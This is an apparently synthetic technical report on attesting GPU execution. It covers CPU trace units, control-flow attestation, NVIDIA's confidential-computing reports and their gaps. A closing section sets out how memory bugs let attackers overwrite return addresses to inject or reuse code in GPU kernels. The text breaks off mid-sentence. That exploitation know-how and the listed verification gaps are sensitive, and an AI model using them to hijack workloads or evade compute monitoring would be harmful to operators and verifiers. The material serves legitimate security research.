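# Tracing and attesting what runs inside a GPU

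## Execution evidence on CPUs, and how a GPU runs a kernel

Remote attestation lets one computer, called the prover, give an outside party, called the verifier, evidence about the software it runs. *Whole-Program and Non-Bare-Metal Control-Flow Attestation* (Yadav, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an agent on the prover takes measurements. A compromised prover could report anything, so hardware that the verifier trusts has to authenticate the measurements. On older systems that hardware was a separate security chip. Newer ones have a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the ordinary operating system cannot access. The verifier compares the measurements with a reference value or model computed in advance from a copy of the software known to be good.

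The simplest measurement, a load-time measurement, is a cryptographic hash of a program's bytes that trusted code computes just before the program starts. If the hash matches the reference, the verifier knows which code was loaded, but not how it ran afterward. A program stores return addresses in memory to track where to resume when each function ends. An attacker who finds a memory bug can overwrite these addresses to run pieces of the program's own code in an unintended order. The hash still matches because the attack doesn't change the code bytes.

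Graphics processing units (GPUs) are processors built to run thousands of threads at once, and data centres use them for scientific computing and AI. A data-centre GPU can sign a report of its configuration and the firmware it booted. A verifier may also want to know which programs the GPU then ran and what path each of them took, which the report doesn't show. CPUs have hardware that records this kind of information, so they are a useful standard for judging GPUs.

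### What a CPU trace unit records

A trace unit is a part of the processor that records a program's branches as they happen. Arm's family of trace units is called CoreSight. Intel's is called Processor Trace and first appeared in the fifth generation of Core processors. To save space, the trace omits anything that can be worked out from the program's code. A stretch of code without jumps needs no record because, according to Intel's manual, the processor will run it from start to end. A jump whose target is given in the instruction needs no record either. The trace records only the points where the code allows more than one continuation.

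The ten-line program below adds up the absolute values of three numbers and passes the sum to a function chosen at run time. Each line corresponds roughly to one machine instruction.

```
 1         i = 0
 2  loop:  if a[i] < 0, jump to neg
 3         s = s + a[i]
 4         jump to next
 5  neg:   s = s - a[i]
 6  next:  i = i + 1
 7         if i < 3, jump to loop
 8         call the function whose address is in f
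 9         store the value it returned
10         system call: exit
```

Suppose that the numbers are 5, −2 and 7, that s starts at zero, and that f holds the address of a function named `report`, which has no branches of its own. The processor executes eighteen of these lines in all, plus the body of `report`. Leaving housekeeping packets aside, the trace unit emits five packets, named here as Ge, Cui and Jaeger (2017), in *GRIFFIN*, name them:

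| Packet | Contents | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| PGE (packet generation enable) | address of line 1 | tracing begins |
| TNT (taken/not-taken) | 0 1 1 1 0 0 | lines 2 and 7, three times round the loop |
| TIP (target address) | address of `report` | the indirect call at line 8 |
| TNT | 1 | the return from `report` |
| PGD (packet generation disable) | end marker | the system call, where tracing of user code stops |

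A 1 means the program took the jump. A short TNT packet holds up to six of these bits in one byte, and a long one holds 47. An address packet takes at most eight bytes, and fewer when the upper bytes of the address match those of the previous one. With the packet sizes Ge and colleagues list, this whole run fits into 26 bytes.

The decoder is ordinary software that runs afterwards, and it needs the program's binary as well as the packets. It starts at line 1 and reaches a conditional jump at line 2, where it reads the first bit. The bit is 0, so the program went on to line 3. Line 4 needs no trace data. At line 7 the second bit, a 1, sends the decoder back to line 2, where the third bit, another 1, sends it to line 5 for the negative number. The fourth bit starts the last pass, and the two zeros take the decoder through line 3 and out of the loop. At line 8 the decoder can't get the destination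 from the binary, since f could point anywhere, so it uses the address in the TIP packet. The return needs only one bit because it goes back to the instruction after the matching call, which the decoder already knows.

If an attacker overwrites f, the first TNT packet stays the same and the TIP packet shows the wrong function. If the attacker overwrites the return address instead, the return no longer matches its call, so the hardware cannot compress it to one bit and emits a TIP packet with the real destination. If the attacker changes the 7 to 700, the trace stays the same because it records the program's path and not its data.

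The trace also means little by itself. The bits 0 1 1 1 0 0 would decode just as well against another program with a similar shape, so the decoder "must know precisely which instruction was being executed", according to *perf intel pt*, the documentation of the Linux tool for these traces. Execution evidence therefore needs load-time measurement and does not replace it. Programs that generate code while they run make this harder. Ge and colleagues had to rework the Firefox browser's compiler so that it never changed existing code in place, because otherwise their decoder could have matched packets against outdated code.

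The packets go directly to physical memory, into buffers that system software chose beforehand, or to another output that the same software selects. A traced program cannot access those buffers as long as the operating system keeps them out of the program's address space. The operating system, however, controls tracing through special registers, one set for each logical processor, which only privileged code can write. Clearing one bit, TraceEn, stops the packets. Privileged software can also leave branches out of the trace less visibly, by limiting tracing to one process, one privilege level or one range of addresses. Tracing can also stop by accident. On some processors, according to Intel (2022), entering virtualization mode clears TraceEn, and any later attempt to write the trace control register raises a fault.

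### From a debugging aid to evidence

Intel built Processor Trace for debugging. The idea of using a recorded execution path as evidence developed separately, in software on small embedded devices. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan, Davi and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as control-flow attestation, in which a prover records the path a program took and reports it to a verifier, which checks it against the allowed paths. Control-flow integrity, an older technique, checks each jump as it happens and blocks the bad ones, but sends no report. The two often use the same mechanisms, so it is easy to mistake overhead measured for one as applying to the other.

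C-FLAT rewrites the program so that every transfer between basic blocks (stretches of code without a jump) calls into a trusted service, which Arm's TrustZone hardware shields from the rest of the device. The service keeps a running hash. If the program visits blocks b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, the service computes

hₖ = H(bₖ ‖ hₖ₋₁), starting from h₀ = 0,

where H is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ joins two strings. In the ten-line program the second trip round the loop visits line 2, then line 5, then lines 6 and 7, and so yields H(b₆₋₇ ‖ H(b₅ ‖ H(b₂ ‖ 0))). C-FLAT saves the hash and starts afresh each time a loop repeats, so the verifier can also learn how often the loop ran. The test case was the control program of a syringe pump, where the evidence can show whether the pump delivered the requested dose.

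A hash is compact, but the verifier can only look it up in a table of acceptable values or run a copy of the program on the same input and compare. Twenty independent branches allow 2²⁰ paths, more than a million, so the table soon becomes impractical. The alternative is to send a log. *TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024), for instance, uses a log of the destination of every branch. A verifier can follow such a log through the program's control-flow graph, which has a node for each basic block and an edge for each permitted transfer, and find exactly where a run departed from it. OAT, a system Yadav describes, logs one bit per conditional branch plus the addresses of returns and indirect calls, much like a software version of Intel's packet scheme.

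Yadav finds that the earlier software schemes slow a program by factors of up to 100 to 1,000 when they cover its whole execution, mainly because each recorded branch forces a switch into the trusted environment and back. Their published overheads are much lower because the systems covered only selected parts of a program, or very small programs. Yadav's own system, Blast, instead writes to a protected local log and numbers whole paths rather than single branches. It reduces the average overhead to 67% on a suite of embedded benchmarks.

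A trace unit removes most of this overhead because it records in parallel with the program. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA and two British universities, puts the overhead of such approaches below 5% and cites two systems. The first, described in *Log-Based Control Flow Attestation for Embedded Devices* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2019), combines TrustZone with CoreSight. The second, by Ge and colleagues, enforces control-flow integrity. On SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of processor-heavy programs, recording alone slowed execution by 4.7% on average. Rebuilding the paths raised that to 8.3%, and the full check, which compared every indirect jump with a permitted list and every return with its call, raised it to 9.5%. These figures also depend on otherwise idle processor cores, which did the decoding. "Below 5%" is therefore the overhead of recording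 the trace, not of checking it. In attestation, a remote verifier could do the decoding, but the prover would then have to store and send the trace.

In *LO-FAT* (2017), Dessouky, Zeitouni, Nyman and colleagues proposed dedicated attestation hardware with no performance overhead. They argued that Intel's trace unit is not directly usable because it reports only events that static analysis cannot infer. A verifier with the binary can infer the rest, as the walk through the ten-line program shows, so the remaining objection is the work of decoding. Later projects used off-the-shelf hardware. In *RAP-Track*, Joia Neto, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes record paths with the trace units of commodity microcontrollers. In *Retrofitting Remote Control Flow Attestation for Arm TrustZone*, Burmester built a working prototype on CoreSight and found the overhead generally reasonable for typical applications.

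What these projects add to the trace unit matters as much as the unit itself, because a debugging trace does not have to convince anyone who suspects its owner. To count as evidence, a trace must first be complete. An older Intel feature, the Last Branch Record, keeps only the most recent handful of jumps, so an attacker can fill it with innocent ones before anyone looks. A defence built on it checked fewer than 0.1% of the returns in a web-server trace that Ge and colleagues collected. Processor Trace has no such fixed limit, but its internal buffer can overflow, and the processor then drops packets and inserts an overflow packet to mark the loss. A developer can ignore the gap, but a verifier has to decide whether to accept a run with part of its trace missing.

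The traced code must also have no access to its own trace. *HPCCFA* (2026), a control-flow attestation design for enclaves (programs that run in isolation from the rest of the system), explicitly requires the collection mechanism to write to a buffer that a more privileged monitor controls and that neither the traced program nor any other software less privileged than the monitor can access. If the measurements are stored inside the traced enclave instead, an attacker who takes it over can edit them before they leave the enclave.

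The trace also needs a signature, or a message authentication code computed with a secret key, because otherwise anyone between the prover and the verifier could forge a clean trace. The verifier also needs proof that the trace is fresh, or the prover could record one good run and keep resending it. Usually the verifier sends a new random value, called a challenge, and the prover must bind its report to it. Intel's packets contain neither a signature nor a challenge, so some trusted component has to add both. A compromised prover may also send nothing, so the verifier has to treat a missing report as a failed check.

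### How a GPU runs a kernel

In GPU programming, a kernel is a program that software on the CPU launches on the GPU. The core of an operating system is also called a kernel, so this report always calls it the operating-system kernel. The CPU software specifies how many threads should run the GPU kernel and how to group them into blocks. All the blocks in one launch form the grid. To take the absolute values of a million numbers, a programmer might give each thread one number and put 256 threads in a block, which makes a grid of 3,907 blocks.

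An NVIDIA GPU consists of an array of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and each block runs on one of them. The SM splits the block into warps of 32 threads, and all the threads in a warp execute the same instruction together, each on its own data. Here each block has eight warps, and the whole launch has 31,256. AMD GPUs work the same way, but AMD calls the SM a compute unit and the warp a wave.

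Threads that move together run into trouble at a branch. Suppose the kernel contains the choice from the earlier program: if the number is negative, negate it, else keep it. In one particular warp, threads 0 to 19 hold positive numbers and threads 20 to 31 negative ones. The threads disagree, and the warp diverges. The hardware then runs the two arms one after the other, and for each arm it switches off the threads that do not belong there. A 32-bit value, the active mask, says which threads are taking part:

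| Step | Active threads | Active mask (hexadecimal) | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–31 | FFFFFFFF | compare the number with zero |
| 2 | 0–19 | 000FFFFF | keep the number |
| 3 | 20–31 | FFF00000 | negate the number |
| 4 | 0–31 | FFFFFFFF | store the result |

At step 4 the warp has reconverged. The compiler marks such meeting points in advance with instructions of their own. (It would probably turn a choice as short as this one into code without any branch; longer arms behave as the table shows.)

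One bit was enough to record the branch on line 2 of the CPU program, but the same branch in a warp has 32 outcomes, one per thread. When all the threads agree, a single entry can record the branch for the whole warp, and Lindenmeier and colleagues use this to cut the volume of their traces by up to 32 times. When the threads disagree, a faithful record has to show that both arms ran and which threads took each. The trace also has to identify the warp, either by labelling every entry or by giving each warp its own stream. A CPU trace unit follows one logical processor, and Ge and colleagues could separate the threads' traces by saving and restoring the trace settings whenever the operating system switched threads. An SM has many warps in flight and constantly switches among them in hardware, without the operating system.

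Otherwise, GPU machine code resembles CPU machine code. NVIDIA's compiler translates a kernel first into an intermediate language called PTX and then into SASS, the GPU's native code. SASS has direct branches, indirect branches through a table, function calls, returns and an instruction that ends the thread. In principle, a GPU trace could follow Intel's scheme and record bits for conditional branches and addresses for indirect jumps and returns. According to Lindenmeier and colleagues, however, no hardware tracing facility comparable to Intel's or Arm's is publicly available for NVIDIA GPUs. AMD's GPUs do have a trace unit, called thread trace.

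Before any of this happens, the kernel has to get to the GPU. The CPU program's file contains the kernel as SASS, PTX or both. When the program calls a launch function such as `cudaLaunchKernel`, NVIDIA's runtime library selects the SASS version that suits the GPU, or compiles one from PTX, and has it copied into GPU memory. The library passes the launch to the driver, which works with the operating-system kernel to set up a command queue in memory that the GPU can read. A launch command identifies the code and gives the dimensions of the grid and the blocks. The GPU takes the command from the queue and assigns blocks to its SMs as the SMs become free, until every thread has reached its exit instruction.

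Nothing along this route checks that the kernel is the one the programmer meant. Lindenmeier and colleagues stress that the runtime does not verify this and that tracing the CPU will not fill the gap. The CPU treats a kernel as data and never branches into it, so even a perfect Processor Trace of the host program would show the call to the launch function and, some time later, the code that reads the results. If someone had swapped the kernel in between, the trace could look the same. An entry called a launch record has to connect the CPU and GPU sides by recording which kernel started, with what configuration, and from where in the CPU program.

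### Two adversaries and four tests

Whether a verifier should believe any of these records depends on whom it suspects, and the sources differ on this even though they use similar terms. Ge and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control the operating-system kernel. Lindenmeier and colleagues likewise trust the operating system, as well as the GPU driver, NVIDIA's runtime and the agent that collects the traces. Their adversary is an outsider who exploits a bug on an honest host. In their example, a robot's sensors pick up malicious input that overflows a buffer in the program or in one of its GPU kernels. In a data centre, the adversary could be a stranger who sends a crafted request to a service. In both cases, the machine's owner wants the attack discovered as much as the verifier does.

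The second adversary is the hostile host, where the operator, the operating system or the driver is the suspect. Customers face this adversary when they rent GPUs and do not want to take the provider's word for what ran on them. A hostile host controls all the mechanisms described above, so it can clear TraceEn, set a filter that leaves out the relevant code, edit the buffer before anyone signs it, or put a different kernel in the queue. Yadav shows that control-flow attestation schemes which trust the operating system fail once an attacker controls it, because their security depends on things the operating system manages: the memory protection that prevents code injection, the integrity of the recording code, the log, and the state of a paused program. Yadav's remedy, Sulfur, places a trusted monitor beneath a modified operating system and has the monitor check sensitive changes before they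 take effect. It adds only 1.94% overhead compared with attestation on ordinary Linux. Attestation on a CPU can therefore work despite a hostile operating system, though Sulfur requires redesigning that operating system and relies on particular features of Arm processors. On a GPU, the verifier must also account for the driver and for firmware whose source NVIDIA does not publish.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly and honestly for a claim to hold. It can include the whole host when the adversary is an outsider, but only parts the host cannot tamper with when the host itself is hostile. The same trace can be solid evidence in the first case and worthless in the second, so the risk of forgery has to be assessed separately for each adversary.

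It is only one of four tests. Another is coverage, which concerns which events are recorded, for how many of the warps, and what happens to events that do not fit. For example, a list of launches and a log of every branch are both execution records, but they support very different conclusions.

Overhead is the third, and it includes storing and processing the trace as well as the program slowdown that papers tend to report in their abstracts. When Ge and colleagues ran their full check on a single benchmark, a Go-playing program from the SPEC set, on a four-core desktop CPU, the backlog of undecoded trace reached 445 megabytes.

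The last test is whether the verifier has a reference to compare the record with. This is manageable for a syringe pump, because the program is small and someone can list its acceptable runs. GPU kernels often come from closed libraries such as NVIDIA's TensorRT, so the verifier may have to derive the permitted paths from SASS without source code. Frameworks such as PyTorch can also generate kernels while the application runs, and without a reference for these, even a perfect trace would not show whether the execution was permitted. Lindenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a control-flow graph prepared offline cannot cover such kernels, and leave them to future work.

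## What NVIDIA's signed GPU report covers

NVIDIA writes and signs all of the firmware on its GPUs and publishes the hashes that correct copies should produce, so a verifier can check a GPU's firmware against them. The H100, the first Hopper GPU, introduced a confidential-computing mode that relies on this check, and the newer Blackwell generation also has it. NVIDIA designed the mode to protect customers against a hostile host.

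### The virtual machine around the GPU

A GPU cannot provide this protection alone, because its work comes from software on the CPU, and that software also needs shielding from the host. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) never obtains. The CPU also signs a report containing hashes of the software that the machine booted. The operator assigns the GPU to this virtual machine, and NVIDIA's driver runs inside it.

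All traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU crosses the PCIe bus, where the host can read or change it. The GPU also cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory. The driver therefore encrypts data and places it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. According to NVIDIA's technical introduction to the mode, the driver also encrypts and signs command buffers and kernels before they cross the bus.

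Inside the GPU, the SMs work on plaintext. The H100 does not encrypt data in its memory chips, which share a package with the processor, because NVIDIA considers them safe from everyday physical attack tools. The threat model excludes attackers who open the package and denial of service by the host.

### Three processors and the boot chain

Besides its SMs, the GPU contains small control processors that run NVIDIA's firmware. Three of them matter here:

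| Processor | Main tasks in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | boots first and checks the firmware for the GSP |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | checks or decrypts incoming commands and data, wipes memory and probably produces the signed report |

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how an H100 starts up:

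1. The FSP's built-in boot code checks the FSP's firmware. On some boards a separate security chip checks it as well.
2. The driver places two firmware images for the GSP in ordinary system memory. It sends the FSP the address of the smaller one, with the hashes, public keys and signatures needed to check it.
3. The FSP copies the smaller image, verifies its signature and lets it run.
4. That small program copies the main GSP firmware into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it.
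5. The GSP starts SEC2, according to an NVIDIA engineer on the company's forum. This step happens entirely inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it.

A hostile host can alter the images at step 2 because they are in unprotected memory, but an altered image fails the signature check. According to the NVIDIA white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), hardware prevents changes to the firmware once it has loaded, until the next reset. The order may differ on Blackwell. Gu and colleagues found driver code that can start the GSP through SEC2 instead of the FSP, and they suspect NVIDIA is moving early security work to SEC2.

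The GSP and the driver then open an encrypted session. They use SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices, and a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. They derive 44 keys from this secret: six for traffic with the GSP, six for traffic with SEC2, and 32 for the eight copy engines, which move data into and out of GPU memory. Encrypted messages carry an authentication tag that exposes any change. Both ends also count messages, so the check fails if the host resends an old one.

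Finally, in confidential mode the GPU blocks most of the host's direct access. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the GPU's entire 16-megabyte window of control registers, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations returned anything useful. NVIDIA has not published what those locations do or why the host needs them, and Gu and colleagues ask it to do so.

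### What the report contains

To request a report, the verifier sends the GPU a random challenge of at least 128 bits. The GPU includes the challenge in the report and signs the report with an attestation key. It derives this key at each full reset from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware, so different firmware should yield a different key. Another key, unique to the chip and fixed at the factory, signs the attestation key's certificate. A chain of certificates links that certificate to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

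The body of the report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Another block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. The verifier uses these version numbers to fetch the matching reference hashes from NVIDIA and compares them with the records. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

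| Subject | Evidence in the report |
|---|---|
| Device | certificates for a genuine NVIDIA GPU with its own identity |
| Firmware | hashes of components; driver and VBIOS versions |
| Security settings | configuration measurements, which distinguish full confidential mode from developer mode |
| Kernels loaded after boot | none |
| Launches, their order and grid sizes | none |
| Paths taken inside a kernel | none |
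| Time spent computing | none |

A GPU that has stood idle since boot and one that has trained a model for a week would give the same measurements if their firmware and settings match. The random challenge proves that the GPU produced the report recently, but the hashes still describe what it loaded at boot. In the release notes for its confidential-computing software, NVIDIA (2025) recommends attesting regularly. Repeated attestation can reveal that someone has reset the GPU into a different mode or loaded other firmware, but not which kernels the GPU has run.

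A user on NVIDIA's developer forum asked whether the report could identify the process, container or model running at a given moment (*Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*). The report format that Gu and colleagues describe has no record for any of these.

The same NVIDIA software can attest a supported GPU outside confidential mode. The report can still establish which device and firmware are present, but the host keeps its ordinary access to the GPU. To infer anything about the workload, a verifier needs both confidential mode and the virtual machine's own report.

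### The indirect argument

With both reports, a verifier can reason about the workload without any record of it:

1. The CPU's signed report identifies the software that the virtual machine booted.
2. The GPU's signed report identifies a genuine GPU with NVIDIA's firmware and confidential mode on.
3. Only the virtual machine has the session keys, so only its software can send the GPU commands.
4. The GPU therefore runs the kernels that this software sends, and no others.

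If the measured software launches only one known set of kernels, the verifier can conclude that the GPU ran nothing else. This argument is strong against a hostile host. A cloud provider would need the keys to add its own kernel to the queue, and booting the virtual machine with different software would change the CPU's measurements.

A setting called the Ready state is supposed to enforce the order of these checks. In full confidential mode, the driver refuses work until someone sets it. According to the documentation for NVIDIA's attestation software, a successful attestation does not set it automatically, so the user or the software managing the machine must do so with a separate command. The Ready state therefore does not prove that anyone has checked the GPU's report, and an outside verifier should examine both reports itself.

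The first step of the argument covers only the virtual machine's state at boot, when the CPU measures it, and people can change what runs in it afterwards. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way for this to happen. Many cloud services run their software under Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. A Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine and act there as root, the user with full rights. The administrator could then start a different program on the GPU without changing either report.

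The proposed remedy is to measure the machine-learning application as well. A module in the virtual machine's operating-system kernel, which the boot measurement covers, hashes the application and signs the result. A service in its own trusted execution environment compares the signed hash with the customer's policy and releases the decryption keys only if they match. An administrator who starts another program gets no keys and so cannot read the protected data or model, but that program can still use the GPU for something else. The hash also identifies only the application, not which GPU kernels it launches or in what order, and these can vary.

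A bug in the measured software breaks the argument at step 4. Suppose the virtual machine runs a text-generation server, and a crafted request overflows one of the server's buffers. The attacker now controls a program that can launch kernels. The driver encrypts the attacker's kernels just as it would the owner's, and the GPU accepts them because they come from the right virtual machine. All the measurements still match. Gu and colleagues count the virtual machine as part of the trusted computing base and conclude that any compromise of it also undermines the GPU's integrity. They cite twelve studies that found security flaws in the CPU technologies meant to isolate the virtual machine.

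The bug may also be in the kernel, even if the server that launches it works correctly. Malicious input can then divert the kernel after the GPU has loaded the right code, so even a complete and accurate launch record would look normal. Encryption does not help, because the malicious input still arrives intact.

Code compiled at run time poses a different problem, which arises even when everything works as intended. The boot measurement can cover PyTorch and NVIDIA's compiler, but not the kernels they generate, which do not exist yet. The kernels' machine code may depend on the model, the size of the input and the type of GPU. The verifier can still conclude that the GPU runs what the software sends, but cannot tell from the hashes which code the software sent. To find out, the verifier would have to repeat the compilation with the same inputs or have the software hash each kernel before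 launching it. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, also stores compiled kernels in a cache that can outlast a run. If the cache is on a disk that the boot measurement leaves out, the next run may load machine code that no one has checked.

The argument is therefore strongest against a hostile host and weakest against an outsider who exploits a bug. Its strength also depends on who is verifying. A customer who rents the machine chooses the software in the virtual machine and only has to rule out interference by the provider. A third party who wants to know what the customer computed has a harder task, because the customer controls the software that holds the session keys. This verifier has to insist on known software that cannot launch anything else, which rules out most general-purpose machines where the customer can log in and run programs.

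The argument needs no trace, so its only overhead is that of confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured this overhead on a server with eight B200s. Confidential mode reduced throughput when running language models by about 1–3% on a well-configured system and 30–40% with standard software settings. Training on all eight GPUs had an overhead of 10–13%. Schambach and colleagues reported a much higher overhead of 35% to 62.8% for a small language model on an H200, a later Hopper GPU, with the worst results for small batches. Their extra application measurement added no noticeable overhead.

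### What NVIDIA keeps closed

Step 3 of the argument, that only the virtual machine can command the GPU, is hard for outsiders to check. NVIDIA has published the source code of its attestation tools and its kernel-mode driver, which runs inside the operating-system kernel. The CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver, which prepare GPU kernel launches, are available only as binaries, and the firmware of the FSP, GSP and SEC2 is also closed-source. NVIDIA also does not document the hardware schedulers that assign blocks to SMs and choose which warp runs next, so a verifier could not predict the order of execution even if it had every launch command.

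Gu and colleagues used a server with eight H100s and assigned one to a confidential virtual machine. They added logging to the open driver to see when it contacted each processor on the GPU. The CUDA libraries are closed, so they modified other libraries that CUDA depends on, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, and watched the calls to them. They extracted the names of 1,588 driver commands from NVIDIA's development kit to decode the log. Then they compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents, which are more detailed than its white papers but use broad legal language that can describe many designs.

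Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its messages to the GSP but leaves the queue's bookkeeping in plaintext, including the pointers that mark the next message to read or write. A hostile host may be able to reorder, repeat or drop messages by changing these pointers, but it cannot write new messages. The researchers found similar unprotected structures in a channel to SEC2. An attacker might be able to use them to redirect the GPU to a different list of commands, but SEC2 checks signatures on the commands and may reject the false ones. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

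The researchers could not reach a conclusion about how CUDA launches kernels, the route that matters most here. They saw the user-mode driver fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, but the rest happens in closed code. Their account of how kernel code and launch settings reach the GPU is "reasoned speculation" based on what the security design would require. The claim that the driver encrypts and signs every command buffer and kernel therefore relies on NVIDIA's own statements, with partial support from outside measurements.

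Those measurements do not show which processor receives the launches. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode increased the time to submit one kernel from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. They believe every submission passes through an encrypted channel to the GSP, and they attribute the increase to that channel. Gu and colleagues instead expect SEC2 to check the launch commands.

The sources also differ on which processor produces the signed report. In a 2023 conference talk, NVIDIA staff said it was the FSP. In its patents, the company gives this role to SEC2, and Gu and colleagues follow the patents. However, the certificates they extracted from an H100 tie the device's identity to the boot code of a third processor, the GSP. Gu and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA moved functions between processors as the design evolved. They argue that the answer doesn't affect security because the FSP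 and SEC2 are both inside the trusted boundary.

That is reasonable for today's report. It would matter more if NVIDIA wanted to add launch records, because the processor that signs them would have to observe the launches or receive a record of them from one that does. If Asad and Grunseid are right, the GSP already handles every submission and could at least count them. If launches bypass the GSP, NVIDIA would have to make the change elsewhere, perhaps in hardware that firmware cannot alter.

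### Secrecy against observation

Confidential mode also removes some of the evidence that an ordinary GPU can provide. An H100 has three settings. CC-Off is normal operation. CC-On activates every protection and disables all performance counters, the hardware registers that count events such as executed instructions. CC-DevTools re-enables the counters so that developers can find out why a program is slow.

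The counters are disabled because they can serve as a side channel, a source of indirect clues about secret data. A host that could read how many instructions a kernel executed, or how much memory it used, might infer something about the model or its input. The same numbers could help a verifier check that the expected kernel ran. NVIDIA's two descriptions of CC-DevTools differ on how much protection remains. According to Nertney's white paper, encryption stays on and only the paths the tools need are open. The company's technical introduction calls CC-DevTools a partial mode "with security protections disabled".

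NVIDIA's 2025 release notes state that attestation clearly identifies a GPU booted in developer mode and fails. A careful verifier therefore cannot have both a passing report and performance counters on the same GPU at once. A GPU in developer mode still accepts work immediately, because that mode sets the Ready state by default.

Even in developer mode, NVIDIA's tools make little use of the counters. According to NVIDIA's *CUPTI Release Notes*, CUPTI, the library that CUDA profiling tools build on, did not work in CC-On at all when CUDA 12.2 Update 1 introduced confidential computing. In CC-DevTools, that version could report events such as kernel launches and memory copies, but its functions for reading counters and for sampling which instructions were running returned an error. Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for examining single kernels, cannot profile in any confidential-computing mode,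 including CC-DevTools, according to its *Known Issues* page. When NVIDIA introduced the developer mode, the tool it named was Nsight Systems, which shows a timeline of the whole program.

Newer releases have changed little. CUDA 12.8 introduced a hardware method for recording when kernels start and finish on Blackwell, but did not support it on confidential systems. NVIDIA expected to lift that limit later. CUDA 12.9 added records of when the system replaces its encryption keys, which explain pauses in a program but don't describe its kernels. More recent versions of CUPTI can use an older timing method where the hardware method is unavailable, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Updates in 2026.2.1* for Nsight Compute lists several bug fixes, and version 2026.2.0 added support for CUDA 13.3 and more GPU models.

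Tests from June 2026 suggest that the restriction still applies. Asad and Grunseid could start Nsight Systems on a confidential B200, but its CUDA tracing turned off automatically. They could time individual submissions only in debug mode, which slowed the GPU, so they left those runs out of their performance results. CUDA's standard function for timing work on the GPU could return negative numbers, so they used a clock register on the GPU, which still worked. They regard the negative numbers as a deliberate defence against timing attacks, but NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list the function as unsupported for now and possibly available later.

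The GPU could reduce this conflict between observation and secrecy by encrypting its observations for the virtual machine. It already does this when a kernel accesses memory that it should not. The GSP encrypts a description of the fault and puts it in a staging buffer for the driver to decrypt. Counter values or launch records could in principle be sent the same way. Gu and colleagues found that the host can still see when a new fault arrives, because a pointer to the end of the buffer remains visible. This matters little for faults, which are rare, but if every launch were recorded this way, the host could see when each one happened unless NVIDIA also hid the pointer.

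Encrypting the records with a session key would also prove their origin only to the virtual machine. The driver there has the same key, so anyone who took over the virtual machine could forge a record with a valid tag. For an outside verifier to trust the records, the GPU would have to sign them with its attestation key, as it now signs its firmware measurements.

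## Hijacking a kernel that passed its load-time check

Even a signed launch record would not show that malicious input had diverted a kernel after it started. Programmers write GPU kernels in dialects of C++, which does not stop a program from writing past the end of an array. Attackers have exploited such bugs on CPUs for decades, and researchers have now exploited them in kernels on NVIDIA GPUs.

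### How a memory bug redirects a kernel

On current NVIDIA GPUs, a thread normally keeps a function's return address in a register, where an overflowing array cannot reach it. Sometimes the compiler has to reuse that register, for instance because the function calls itself or has too many variables. It then adds instructions that save the return address to the thread's local memory when the function starts and load it back at the end. Local memory is the thread's stack, which is in the GPU's main memory and also holds the function's arrays.

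Suppose such a function copies a user's data into an array with room for 64 numbers, and the user sends more. The extra numbers run past the end of the array and can overwrite the saved return address. If they do, the function loads the false address when it finishes and jumps to it.

For years researchers believed this was impossible on NVIDIA GPUs. In *Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA*, Miele (2015) could redirect calls to certain functions, but GPUs of that time kept return addresses in a place that nobody had found. In *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) examined GPUs from the Volta generation onwards, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017 with a new instruction set, and found saved return addresses right beside the local variables. They also found that local memory is not fully private to each thread. Any thread in the program can write to any piece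 of it through a second address, so an overflow in an array that all threads share can change another thread's return address.

The false address can point almost anywhere because NVIDIA's page tables, which describe each region of GPU memory, have no execute-permission bit. A CPU uses this bit to refuse to run data as code. Lindenmeier and colleagues still described NVIDIA's GPU memory as lacking it in 2026. The page tables do have a read-only bit, but Guo and colleagues found that the driver left it unset even for pages that hold code. When they set it, it blocked writes. NVIDIA could protect loaded code from being overwritten by changing the driver, but stopping the GPU from running data would require a new bit in the page-table format.

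An attacker who controls a return address can inject code by pointing the address to machine instructions in the malicious input. The attacker can also overwrite the kernel's own code after the GPU has loaded it. In code reuse, the attacker jumps to short fragments of existing code instead of adding instructions. Each fragment ends in a return, which takes the address of the next fragment from the overwritten stack.

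### What researchers have demonstrated

Guo and colleagues confirmed these weaknesses on five GPUs from four generations: the V100, RTX 2070, RTX 3080, A100 and RTX 4090. To see what an attacker could do with them, they set up an image-recognition service on an A100 and added a bug to its code for multiplying a matrix by a vector. A remote user could trigger the bug by sending an unusually large image. The service kept its model's weights in GPU memory between requests, so if one request damaged them, every later user would be affected.

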